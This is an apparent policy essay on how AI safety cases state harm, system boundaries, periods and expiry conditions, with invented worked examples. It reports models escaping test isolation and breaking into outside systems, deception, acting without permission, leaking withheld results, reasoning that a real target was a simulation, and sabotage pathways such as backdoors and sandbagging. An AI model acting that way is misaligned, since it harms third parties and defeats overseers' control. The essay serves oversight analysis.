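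In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) agrees with some of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects the general rule. He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the way people use it, and that deciding which takes skill. Defenders of model-level assurance can make at least three arguments for putting some safety measures in the model.

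Some dangerous abilities are in the model's weights. If a model can design a new pathogen, it has that ability in every product that includes it, and a developer can look for it before any product exists. The phishing example shows that a model can't tell a criminal's request from a marketer's, which is a reason not to rely on refusals, but not a reason to doubt evidence that a model lacks an ability altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to look for new offensive abilities as an early warning, so they accept that such tests are informative.

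Developers also can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so if they had to wait for a specific context, they could never assess one before release. This is a stronger reason to test models than to call them safe, because developers who can't foresee how customers will use a model also can't foresee which permissions customers will give it, and those permissions may make the system dangerous.

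Once a developer releases a model's weights, it has no control over filters, monitors or users, so it can act only on the model itself. Others can still use safeguards outside the model. Email scanners still work, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. They also think the extra risk from open models varies with the type of misuse, citing research that found it low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent.

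The two sides disagree less about evidence than about which dangers matter most. A model can make criminals slightly better at phishing, but they can already do it, and other people can block the attacks. With a weapon that few people can make and nobody can stop, later defences would help much less, and it would matter much more whether the model lacked the ability to help. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that the hard parts of making a biological weapon were obtaining the materials, growing the cells and spreading the weapon, rather than finding information. They accepted that AI could help with those steps too. How much it helps depends on what models can do, so people have to keep testing this as models improve.

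McDermid and colleagues suggest fitting such abilities into traditional engineering by comparing them to "particular risks", a term for failures with far-reaching consequences. For example, fragments from a burst aircraft engine can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at the same time. The harm from the abilities that Google DeepMind tracks depends on the application, so they are not hazards in the usual sense, but they could contribute to harm in so many applications that they deserve attention in advance.

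### How the BIG argument joins the two levels

McDermid, Jia and Habli also helped write the BIG argument, which combines evidence about models and systems in a single safety case. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Habli and colleagues divide the case into four linked modules:

- **Ethics** covers whether the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fair to everyone affected.
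- **System safety** covers the whole system in its setting, including hazards, monitoring and human oversight.
- **Purpose-specific model safety** covers a model trained for one job, such as recognising pedestrians.
- **General-purpose model safety** covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

The ethics module rests on one or more system modules, and each system module rests on one or more model modules. A purpose-specific model may rest on a general-purpose one. Safety requirements pass down from the system to the model, and evidence that the model meets them passes back up.

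Their example is a model that recommends doses of a drug to raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change of dose can seriously harm the patient, so the developers turned this clinical hazard into a requirement for the model. They found that it recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. They then gave the model information about the relative change in dose and penalised large changes in training, which reduced the figure to 8%. The figure is relevant to safety only because of the clinical hazard, and it is needed to tell whether the model contributes to that hazard. At 8%, the model still recommended sudden changes more than twice as often as the doctors made them, so the system module would need another safeguard or a reason to accept the difference.

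Other parts of the system can also loosen the requirements on the model. In another of their examples, a monitor limits the commands that an AI component can send to a drone's propellers. The component then contributes less to the risk of a collision, so its developers may have less to prove about it.

The link is weaker for general-purpose models. The sepsis model's developers knew what their model was for, so they could derive its requirements from the hospital's hazards. A frontier model is built before most of the systems that will contain it, so its developer has no such requirements to work from. For these models, Habli and colleagues start with the claim that the model's capabilities don't cause unacceptable outcomes. For each capability, the developer can argue that the model is unable to cause one or that controls reduce the risk. They insist that the developer define "unacceptable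 outcomes", but acknowledge that safety arguments for frontier models are at an early stage and that nobody has independently scrutinised them.

The BIG argument also proposes not labelling behaviours such as hiding from tests as safe or unsafe. It says developers should make sure that a model doesn't behave that way, and assess the safety risk once they know where it will be used. This division of work is sensible, but the paper doesn't specify what a model's developer should give its customers. Written assumptions like those in ISO 26262 could fill the gap.

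### Models, systems and companies in law

The EU's AI Act draws the same distinction between models and systems. It treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Anyone who develops a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on it about its capabilities and limitations. If the model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

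The Act's duties for AI systems depend on how the system is used. A company that supplies a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, will have to manage the risks from the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The information that model developers pass on to these companies is the closest equivalent to a car part's safety manual, although describing a model's limitations is less demanding than listing assumptions that each customer has to verify.

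Dividing duties this way can leave gaps. Writing software is not in itself on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If RobotCorp gave a general-purpose model the tools and permissions to change its robots' code, the model's developer would have duties under the Act, but RobotCorp might have few that concern the coding agent itself.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should focus on the companies that develop it, rather than on its uses or on individual models. They argue that rules about uses can discourage AI adoption by making compliance expensive, and that rules about models have the wrong target, because powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and their risks also come from the scaffolding and the computing power used to run them. SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, would have applied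 to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Critics objected that as computing became cheaper, the bill would cover many models that were no longer at the frontier, and lawmakers added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on, for example, AI research and development. They would keep rules about models and uses but make them less central. The rules could then also cover activities that have nothing to do with a model's properties, such as guarding algorithmic secrets or watching for sabotage by staff. This is an advantage for safety cases about hosted models, because they depend on the company's ability to keep the weights from being stolen, and no test of the model could provide evidence of that ability.

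However, regulating the company doesn't settle what a safety claim covers. A large developer may have ten models in hundreds of configurations, and its safety case still has to identify one of them. The approach would also miss RobotCorp, which builds a potentially dangerous system but spends too little on AI research to qualify. California's SB 53, enacted less than three months after Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, combines two of the approaches by setting a compute threshold for models and placing heavier duties on companies with large revenues.

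## How do developers' own safety cases and risk reports state the harm and the system?

Anthropic has published arguments about the catastrophic risk from its own models since October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before they continue training a frontier model. Both companies say more about the system than Google DeepMind did in its 2025 safety case, but their main claims still describe the harm mostly with adjectives.

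### Anthropic's sabotage reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes" as very low but not quite negligible. The claim covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in use inside and outside the company, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and Anthropic extends it to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic published the report on 28 October 2025, but the evidence mostly describes the situation up to 20 August (Anthropic, 2025). Bowman and colleagues wrote the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic's policy might later impose, so it didn't have to justify a release.

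This claim is more specific than "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm". The words "misaligned" and "autonomous" clearly exclude human misuse and honest mistakes. But the claim doesn't quantify "catastrophic", and "substantially contribute" could mean anything from writing the decisive piece of code to speeding up a bad project by a few weeks.

The word "later" also complicates the period the claim covers. If a model plants a flaw in 2025 and someone exploits it in 2028, the harm counts against the 2025 claim. A claim about sabotage therefore needs two periods, one in which the system acts and a longer one in which the consequences count. RobotCorp similarly counted harm over the lifetime of the products that contain its agent's code.

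In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 divided the same kind of harm into eight pathways. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists them, including deliberate underperformance in safety research, backdoors in code, poisoned training data for future models, a copy of the model operating on its own outside the company, and sabotaged decisions within major governments. Each is an intermediate outcome that could lead to a catastrophe.

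Listing pathways is a sensible way to work with a loosely defined harm. People can check whether a model has tampered with training data without agreeing on whether a catastrophe starts at 50 deaths or 50,000. But the argument then also depends on the list of pathways being complete. METR accepted that low risk on all eight pathways would mean low sabotage risk overall.

METR also accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but criticised some of the evidence. It reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use the February review because it covers the report as METR first received it. One of the March review's two main criticisms is that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of the company's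 employees, which METR doubted would reliably reveal worrying new abilities. METR also wanted more predictions, specific enough to be proved wrong, about which long tasks the model could complete.

The other main criticism concerns the alignment tests. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from these tests, but METR was "uncertain" about this because the model may have recognised that the test scenarios were artificial.

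METR would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without an incident are almost no evidence about the yearly rate of a rare catastrophe, especially one that by definition comes "later". But METR also gave weight to the absence of dramatic new demonstrations of ability, and weeks of public use are much better evidence about the model's abilities.

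The assured system in the Opus 4.6 report includes safeguards as well as the model. One of Anthropic's general claims is that the model's limits make ambitious harmful actions very difficult "in the presence of the security and monitoring safeguards" that the company describes, so the claim doesn't apply to a copy that runs without them.

One of the eight pathways is sabotage of research at another large AI developer. Anthropic's argument about that pathway would be much weaker if such a developer used Claude at scale with less thorough safeguards than Anthropic's own. METR therefore recommended adding the assumption that no such customer exists to those that determine whether the assessment applies to later models.

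### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several models. One is "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic makes separate claims about internal and external use. For some types of misalignment, it considers catastrophic harm from external use "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". This claim specifies the setting but gives the level of risk only relative to internal use.

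The argument about misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, most of them with a verbal probability. The third is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons for this claim, each of which supports a weaker conclusion on its own. It concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" from its experience with earlier models, and again from its alignment assessment. It concludes that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" from experiments with adversarial training, and again from an examination of how it trained these models.

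That can be legitimate if the reasons are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with even odds of misalignment and that each reason alone would lower the probability to 20%, which means dividing the odds by four. Four independent reasons would divide the odds by 4^4 = 256 and leave a probability of about 0.4%. If all four could fail through the same mistake, the probability would stay near 20%. The real case is probably somewhere in between, since the four reasons concern different things but all depend to some extent on Anthropic noticing misalignment when it is there. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that it may have underestimated how often models recognise tests.

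The third claim matters so much because Anthropic has only modest confidence in what happens if it is false. The sixth claim is that catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If that means a 60% chance, the probability that a model is misaligned and the safeguards fail to contain it is 0.16% in the independent case and 8% in the other. The risk of catastrophe would be lower, because the model would also need the ability and the opportunity to cause one. Words like "somewhat" can be an honest way to express uncertainty, but readers can't combine them without choosing numbers, and those who choose different numbers may accept the same claims and reach very different conclusions.

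Changes in the ratings are hard to interpret too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low" in August, up from "very low" in February. But the corresponding section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was called "Sabotage", and the company has since developed more capable models. The ratings alone don't show how much of the increase comes from the new models and how much from a different way of describing or assessing the risk.

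METR had less information when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report than it had in March, when Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

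Reviewers who see only a document can check whether it defines the system, but not whether the company runs that system. The August report contains an example. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are automatic filters, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first released models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where people give the company feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. These figures count all exchanges and don't show that anyone asked for help with a weapon. During those eleven months, a claim about "Claude with its biological weapons filters" would have been true of the public product but not of the version on the feedback platforms.

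### OpenAI's three stages

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI proposes that developers be required to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star".

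The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to RL training, not to internal or external deployment. They recommend, for example, that developers stop rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, have strong models attack the test environments to find gaps, store transcripts where nobody can alter them, and automatically pause a run after a serious alert. Buhl and colleagues would not accept any of these as a safety objective, because they are measures rather than outcomes. A developer could follow all of them and still not know how likely its training run was to harm anyone.

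By November, OpenAI had connected safety cases to the infrastructure that runs its research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a service called Control Room, which gives each research job an identifier and can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. This requirement defines the system unusually precisely, because engineers can identify and stop a job. However, the link only ensures that somebody approved a case for the job, and the case could still be poor.

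OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the approach to three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's alignment. Once employees use the model for practical work, they can give it access to the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). Because of this access, OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. Earlier that year, OpenAI wrote in its governance framework that its systemic risk assessment process covered externally deployed models and only "in some cases" internal ones.

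At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This leaves open what the protections must prevent. The company tightened its research controls after a break-in at another company, even though the harm was far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. In practice, OpenAI seems to be guarding against a much smaller harm at the research stage, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system, which would be easy to write into a claim.

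A developer can also reach different decisions about closely related systems at different stages. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal article in which OpenAI's head of safety systems says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would go ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further RL training. The two decisions are consistent because the release candidate was a finished model that would have acted for customers, while further training would change the model's behaviour and take place under OpenAI's own controls. But the further training needs its own argument that those controls work.

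| Document | Harm | System | Use | Period | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, Bowman and colleagues | Misaligned actions that contribute to catastrophe | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and later models within a stated scope | Internal and external | Summer 2025 | None; practice for later obligations |
| Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic | The same, through eight pathways | The model with security and monitoring | Internal and external | Extends to similar models while listed assumptions hold | The model was already public when METR reviewed it in March |
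| August 2026 report, Anthropic | "Catastrophic harm" from misalignment, among other dangers | Several models, including one unreleased | Internal and external, with separate claims | Set by coverage dates | Several models, so no single release |
| Training guidelines, OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in training | The model, its test environments and the monitoring | RL training only | One training run | Whether to continue the run |
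| November policy, OpenAI | Whatever "sufficient" protections must prevent | The model with several layers of protection | Research, internal and external | One stage | Whether to move to the next stage |

### When a test harms outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on cyber tasks, without their usual guardrails, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models got out and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. The public never had access to the versions involved, so a safety case about OpenAI's products could have been correct in every detail without preventing the break-in.

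Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aircraft that crashes during a test flight and lands on people who were not passengers. Aircraft makers plan for that possibility, which suggests that testing needs its own safety claim, and that this claim must cover harm to people and organisations not involved in the test.

OpenAI responded by pausing research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also lists stronger isolation, tighter network limits, fewer standing privileges and the removal of potentially vulnerable shared services. Staff who receive an alert about a critical security boundary now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause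 the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

These changes did not fully fix the problem. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access because of a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI now concludes that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone, and it regularly has its strongest models try to break out of it. In a safety case, isolation would now be a claim that needs evidence rather than an assumption.

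Anthropic's incidents, three of which Lu and Bengio described, also began with a false assumption about isolation. An outside evaluation partner made the configuration error. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* summarises the company's account from an October 2026 stock market filing. Four models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems, and in one case the model changed settings and accessed a person's private information. Anthropic notified those affected and suspended certain evaluations and its higher-risk RL environments.

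The earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The system had logs, but nobody was using them to look for this problem. A system boundary that includes "logs" should therefore also specify who or what reads them and how soon.

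The letter also quotes Anthropic's description of how one model, Mythos 5, reasoned. The model recognised that its action would be a real attack if the environment were real, and then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The false assumption had misled both the staff and the model. This assumption also makes the behaviour harder to interpret, because a model that attacks what it takes to be a practice target might not attack a target it knows to be real, or it might persuade itself again that the target is not real.

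Anthropic reports that it found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a statement it later walked back. If the original statement was right, the incidents fall outside a claim about "misaligned autonomous actions" and do not affect Anthropic's sabotage argument. But the cause made little difference to the organisations involved, and nobody can determine the model's goals while an incident is under way, so a claim about testing should cover unauthorised access whatever its cause.

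Internal use for ordinary work is also partly a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations, began to monitor whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. According to Transformer, the model had published benchmark results that OpenAI had told it to keep private. A company that waited until public release to write its first safety case would have had none when it discovered these failures.

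AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise warns that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they begin training or internal deployment. Even that might be too late for some dangers. Westover's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) points out that thieves could steal a company's new algorithms and use them harmfully even if the company never builds a dangerous model. No definition of the model and its surroundings would include that danger, so a safety case needs a claim about the company's security to cover it.

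### Tested and released configurations

GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations run by AISI, which tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The public product has those classifiers on, which is an important difference, and OpenAI may also have changed the model before releasing it.

The result shows that the tested model would sometimes attack a target nobody had asked it to attack, at least in a simulation and without those filters. This is useful evidence about any setting without the filters, including one where a thief has stolen the weights. OpenAI's models were running without their usual guardrails when they broke into Hugging Face, so AISI's configuration may resemble a research environment more closely than it resembles the product.

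AISI's result doesn't give the rate of such attacks in the public product. To estimate that rate, a developer would need two more figures:

*attacks per session = (share of sessions that resemble the test) × (attack rate in the test) × (share of attacks that the filters miss)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one session in 10,000 resembles the simulation, the model attacks in 20% of those, and the filters miss 5% of the attacks. The result is 0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one missed attack per million sessions. A product that handles five million sessions a day would average five missed attacks a day. The formula assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not the filters are on.

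The filters' miss rate is the hardest figure to guess. A filter that reliably blocks people who ask for help with an attack may be worse at detecting an attack that the user never requested. The public version's filters are therefore not a reason to dismiss AISI's finding unless someone has tested them against this behaviour. The best evidence would come from running the same simulations with and without the filters on the version that customers get. The difference would show how much the filters contribute, and the run without them would show how much the safety case depends on keeping them on.

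Mismatches in the opposite direction, where the tested system has more safeguards than the one in use, are more dangerous. A good result with every filter switched on is not evidence that it was safe for contractors to use Claude without its biological weapons filters, or that it is safe for researchers to study a model with its refusals removed. Each configuration in use needs its own evidence, or an argument that it is no more dangerous than one the developer has tested.

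### Models on other companies' servers

Many safety arguments assume that the developer can withdraw a model if something goes wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic representatives told a committee of UK legislators that they would act on credible warnings from the British security services or AISI. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company could halt a model's deployment or training, or decide not to release it, if it controlled the model. Lord Booth Smith, for Anthropic, similarly committed to taking a dangerous model off the market. Both added that this depends on who hosts the model, because developers do not fully control models that run on other companies' infrastructure, as the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reports in *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

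This is less of a problem than with weights that anyone can download, because a cloud company can still switch a model off. But someone has to persuade the company to do so while customers depend on the service, perhaps at night and in another country. OpenAI's 35-second limit applies to its own research infrastructure, not to how quickly a host would respond. Monitoring has similar gaps. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment.

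A developer that counts withdrawal as a safeguard should therefore name the hosts the claim covers, and show for each one who can stop the model and how long it takes. A contract that requires the host to act within an hour would be some evidence, and a successful drill would be better. For a host that has agreed to nothing, the developer should leave withdrawal out of the argument and show that the system is safe enough without it.

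## How would a fully specified claim read, and when would it expire?

Anthropic and OpenAI don't specify the size of the harm in their published claims. RobotCorp's claim defines the harm but not how many copies of the agent may run. To illustrate a fully specified claim, this section therefore uses another invented company, TillCo, with invented numbers. TillCo runs payment software for shops and wants to give a coding agent to its 200 engineers.

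### One dangerous task, with and without tools

TillCo worries that a misaligned agent could help someone steal from its customers. Testers take a copy of the payment software and tell the model to write a change that looks routine and passes the automated tests, but secretly lets an outsider redirect payments. They run the task in two ways:

- **The bare model** gets the relevant files in its prompt and returns one answer. It succeeds in none of 300 trials.
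- **The agent** is the same model with a code search tool, a command line for running tests, and a memory that holds notes from a month of ordinary work on the software. It succeeds in 9 of 300 trials. The testers reset the memory after each trial, so that no trial affects the next.

If the tools and memory made no difference, all nine successes would come from the agent only about once in 500 times, so the gap is probably real.

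TillCo doesn't know how often a misaligned agent would attempt this in use. It assumes one attempt per engineer over six months, or 200 in all. For the bare model, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% per attempt at 95% confidence, so the probability of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is at most

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

For the agent, the estimated rate is 9/300, or 3%, and the probability of at least one success is

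1 − 0.97^200 ≈ 99.8%

The 87% is the highest value that fits the bare model's clean record, and the true probability could be close to zero. The 99.8% is an estimate that doesn't depend much on luck in the trials. The 95% interval for the agent's success rate runs from about 1.4% to 5.6%, and even at 1.4% the probability of at least one success is about 94%.

Three hundred failures in a row can't rule out a success in the next 200 attempts. To bring the upper bound on the chance of any success in k attempts down to a small probability r, testers need about 3k/r trials without a success. For r = 1% and k = 200, that is 60,000 trials. Those trials would still test only the bare model, and its failures are little evidence about an agent that can do more.

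### From a successful task to a severe harm

A success in these trials is a working flaw in a copy of the software, and nobody has lost any money. To turn it into a harm, the safety case has to supply the steps in between. The flaw must get past the monitor and reviewers that the trials left out. It must then go live, and someone with a bank account must use it. Finally, the theft must pass the severity threshold before TillCo stops it. If the threshold is $10 million, TillCo can write the link as

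*P(harm) ≤ attempts × success rate × share of flaws that the checks miss × share of missed flaws that lead to a theft above $10 million*

The right-hand side is the expected number of such thefts, which can't be smaller than the probability of at least one. The inequality holds even if the attempts are not independent, as long as each rate is right for the cases that reach that step.

The last factor depends on TillCo's bank, which won't move more than $30 million a day for the company and checks the accounts every evening. A thief would have to take a third of the daily maximum before the evening check. TillCo's fraud team believes that at most one in ten missed flaws would lead to a theft that large, but no trial supports this opinion.

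The bank's limit also makes a theft of $1 billion very unlikely, because a thief would have to steal every payment for 34 days without anyone noticing. TillCo is more likely to cause a loss that large by sending a faulty update that stops the tills in thousands of shops, much as CrowdStrike's update stopped computers. The testers didn't examine that possibility.

### Two harms and three boundaries

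The table shows what the 600 trials contribute to six possible claims. Each claim is that the system has at most a 1% chance of causing the harm over the six months.

| Harm | Bare model | Agent with tools and memory | Agent with monitor and reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $10 million stolen in a single incident, through a flaw that the system deliberately hid | **Fails to support.** The chance of a working flaw could be as high as 87%. | **Fails to support.** TillCo should expect about six working flaws. | **Does not address.** No trial included the monitor or the reviewers. |
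| More than $1 billion lost in a single incident, from any cause | **Does not address.** Nobody tested whether the model's advice could lead engineers to break the tills. | **Does not address.** Nobody tested whether the agent could send out a faulty update. | **Does not address.** Nobody tested whether TillCo's checks would stop a faulty update. |

Both claims marked "fails to support" remain unsupported even with the fraud team's one-in-ten estimate. With that estimate, the probability of a theft above $10 million is about 45% for the agent without reviewers, and the upper bound for the bare model is about 18%.

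No cell in the table is marked "supports". The trials do support a statement about ability, namely that the bare model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts with these prompts. If a developer put that statement in a report, a hurried reader could easily mistake it for one of the claims in the left-hand column.

The nine successes don't refute the claim about the agent with its monitor and reviewers either, because they don't show how many flaws the checks would catch. They do show how many the checks would have to catch, which TillCo needs to know.

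### The claim in full

TillCo intends to use the agent with the monitor and reviewers, and it chooses the $10 million threshold. Its main claim reads:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, up to 200 TillCo engineers will use the coding agent on TillCo's own software, with no more than 50 copies running at once. The agent consists of version 4.2 of the supplier's model, version 7 of TillCo's scaffold, a code search tool, a command line on an isolated test machine, and a memory that deletes notes after 30 days. It can submit changes but not merge them. A monitor and two reviewers check every change. TillCo is 80% confident that there is at most a 1% chance that this whole system, counting all copies, lets through a flaw that the agent deliberately hid and that someone uses to steal more than $10 million in a single incident before the end of 2029.

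The claim has two end dates, which any claim about sabotage needs. It excludes honest mistakes, flaws that an engineer asked for, and thefts that use stolen passwords, so TillCo needs separate claims about those. It relies on the bank's daily limit but does not assure that the limit will hold.

To support the claim, TillCo has to test its checks. Suppose testers plant 400 hidden flaws among ordinary changes, and the monitor and reviewers catch all of them. The 3/n rule then puts the miss rate below 0.75%. For the agent's success rate, TillCo uses the upper end of what the trials allow at 95% confidence, which is about 5.2%, rather than the 3% estimate. The link becomes

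200 × 0.052 × 0.0075 × 0.1 ≈ 0.8%

The result is only just within the 1% limit. If the checks had missed just one of the 400 flaws, the total would have been about 1.2%, and TillCo could not have made the claim. If the agent made 400 attempts instead of 200, the total would be about 1.6%.

Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so both measured rates are within their bounds with at least 90% confidence. TillCo subtracts another ten percentage points for what it didn't measure, mainly the number of attempts, the fraud team's estimate, and the possibility that the agent hides flaws better than the testers do. Ten points is a guess, and a reviewer might reasonably subtract thirty.

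TillCo also has to explain why 1% is tolerable. Barrett and colleagues don't derive RobotCorp's figure of 1 in 10,000, and they list this as an open doubt about their own case. TillCo could start from the rate of comparable thefts by its own staff, or from the losses its insurer will cover.

### What would end the claim early

The claim expires on 30 June 2027 at the latest, but it can lose its support much sooner. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that an AI safety case state its validity boundaries (the conditions under which it stops holding), the events that require a new assessment, and how information from daily operation will be used to update the case. Without these, a sound case "degrades silently" as the system changes. For TillCo, the conditions might look like this.

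| Condition | At approval | Event that forces a review |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.2 | A new version, or a sudden change in results on a fixed set of daily test prompts |
| Tools | Code search, isolated command line | Any new tool, including one that the agent writes and keeps |
| Memory | Notes last 30 days | Longer storage, or notes about which changes reviewers rejected |
| Permissions | Submit changes | Permission to merge, or to edit the monitor or the tests |
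| Checks | Monitor and two reviewers | A missed flaw, or more changes per reviewer than in the tests |
| Users | 200 TillCo engineers | Use by contractors or another team |
| Scale | 50 copies, 200 assumed attempts | More copies, or signs of more frequent attempts |
| Surroundings | $30 million daily bank limit | A higher limit, or a change in the evening check |
| Outside knowledge | No known method of raising the agent's success rate | A published attack, or a similar incident at another company |
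| Date | 30 June 2027 | The date itself |

Each entry in the last column is a defeater that TillCo has written down in advance, so nobody can argue after an incident that the change was too small to matter.

Some of these events are hard to notice. RobotCorp's case includes a rule against certain teams using the agent, but Barrett and colleagues point out that prohibited use might go undetected. They also doubt that anyone can foresee how continued use will change employees' behaviour, and they don't expect more evidence or better arguments to settle this. TillCo can at least keep planting flaws after deployment to check whether its reviewers are becoming less careful.

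The permissions row includes the tests because an agent that helps write the checking tools can give them all the same blind spot. In RobotCorp's case, a tool the agent helped build doesn't count towards the required variety of tools.

TillCo must also decide what happens when one of these events occurs. A sensible fallback is to withdraw the agent's permission to submit changes and let it only suggest code, which engineers would write and submit themselves. But the agent's earlier changes would still be live. Barrett and colleagues propose that after a confirmed case of scheming, RobotCorp remove everything the agent has contributed since the last verified version, check products already shipped, and recall them if necessary. TillCo can change its live software faster than a robot maker can recall robots, but only if it has recorded which lines the agent wrote.

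### Four months, one year or continuous updates

Google DeepMind's limit, "immediate successors" within four months, is easy to apply because anyone can check the date. But suppose TillCo had used the same wording, and after three months its supplier released a successor that succeeded in 27 of 300 trials instead of 9. The old safety case would still have applied, although the agent would have been three times as likely to succeed.

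The one-year allowance in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues depends on ability rather than the date, so fast progress could use it up in three months. This is a better rule than a fixed date, but someone has to turn "a year of expected improvement" into a number and keep measuring progress against it.

TillCo can calculate its allowance from the link. With the other factors unchanged, the total reaches 1% when the upper bound on the agent's success rate reaches about 6.7%. In a new run of 300 trials, the bound stays below that level if the agent succeeds at most 12 times. TillCo therefore repeats the trials every month and stops the agent from submitting changes if it succeeds 13 times or more. A one-year allowance would be too long if better scaffolds were likely to double the success rate in that time, because the total would rise to about 1.6%.

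Even if the agent's true success rate stays at 3%, about one monthly run in eight will produce 13 or more successes by chance and raise a false alarm. Over five monthly runs, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 50%. Runs of 1,200 trials would almost eliminate false alarms but would take four times as much computation.

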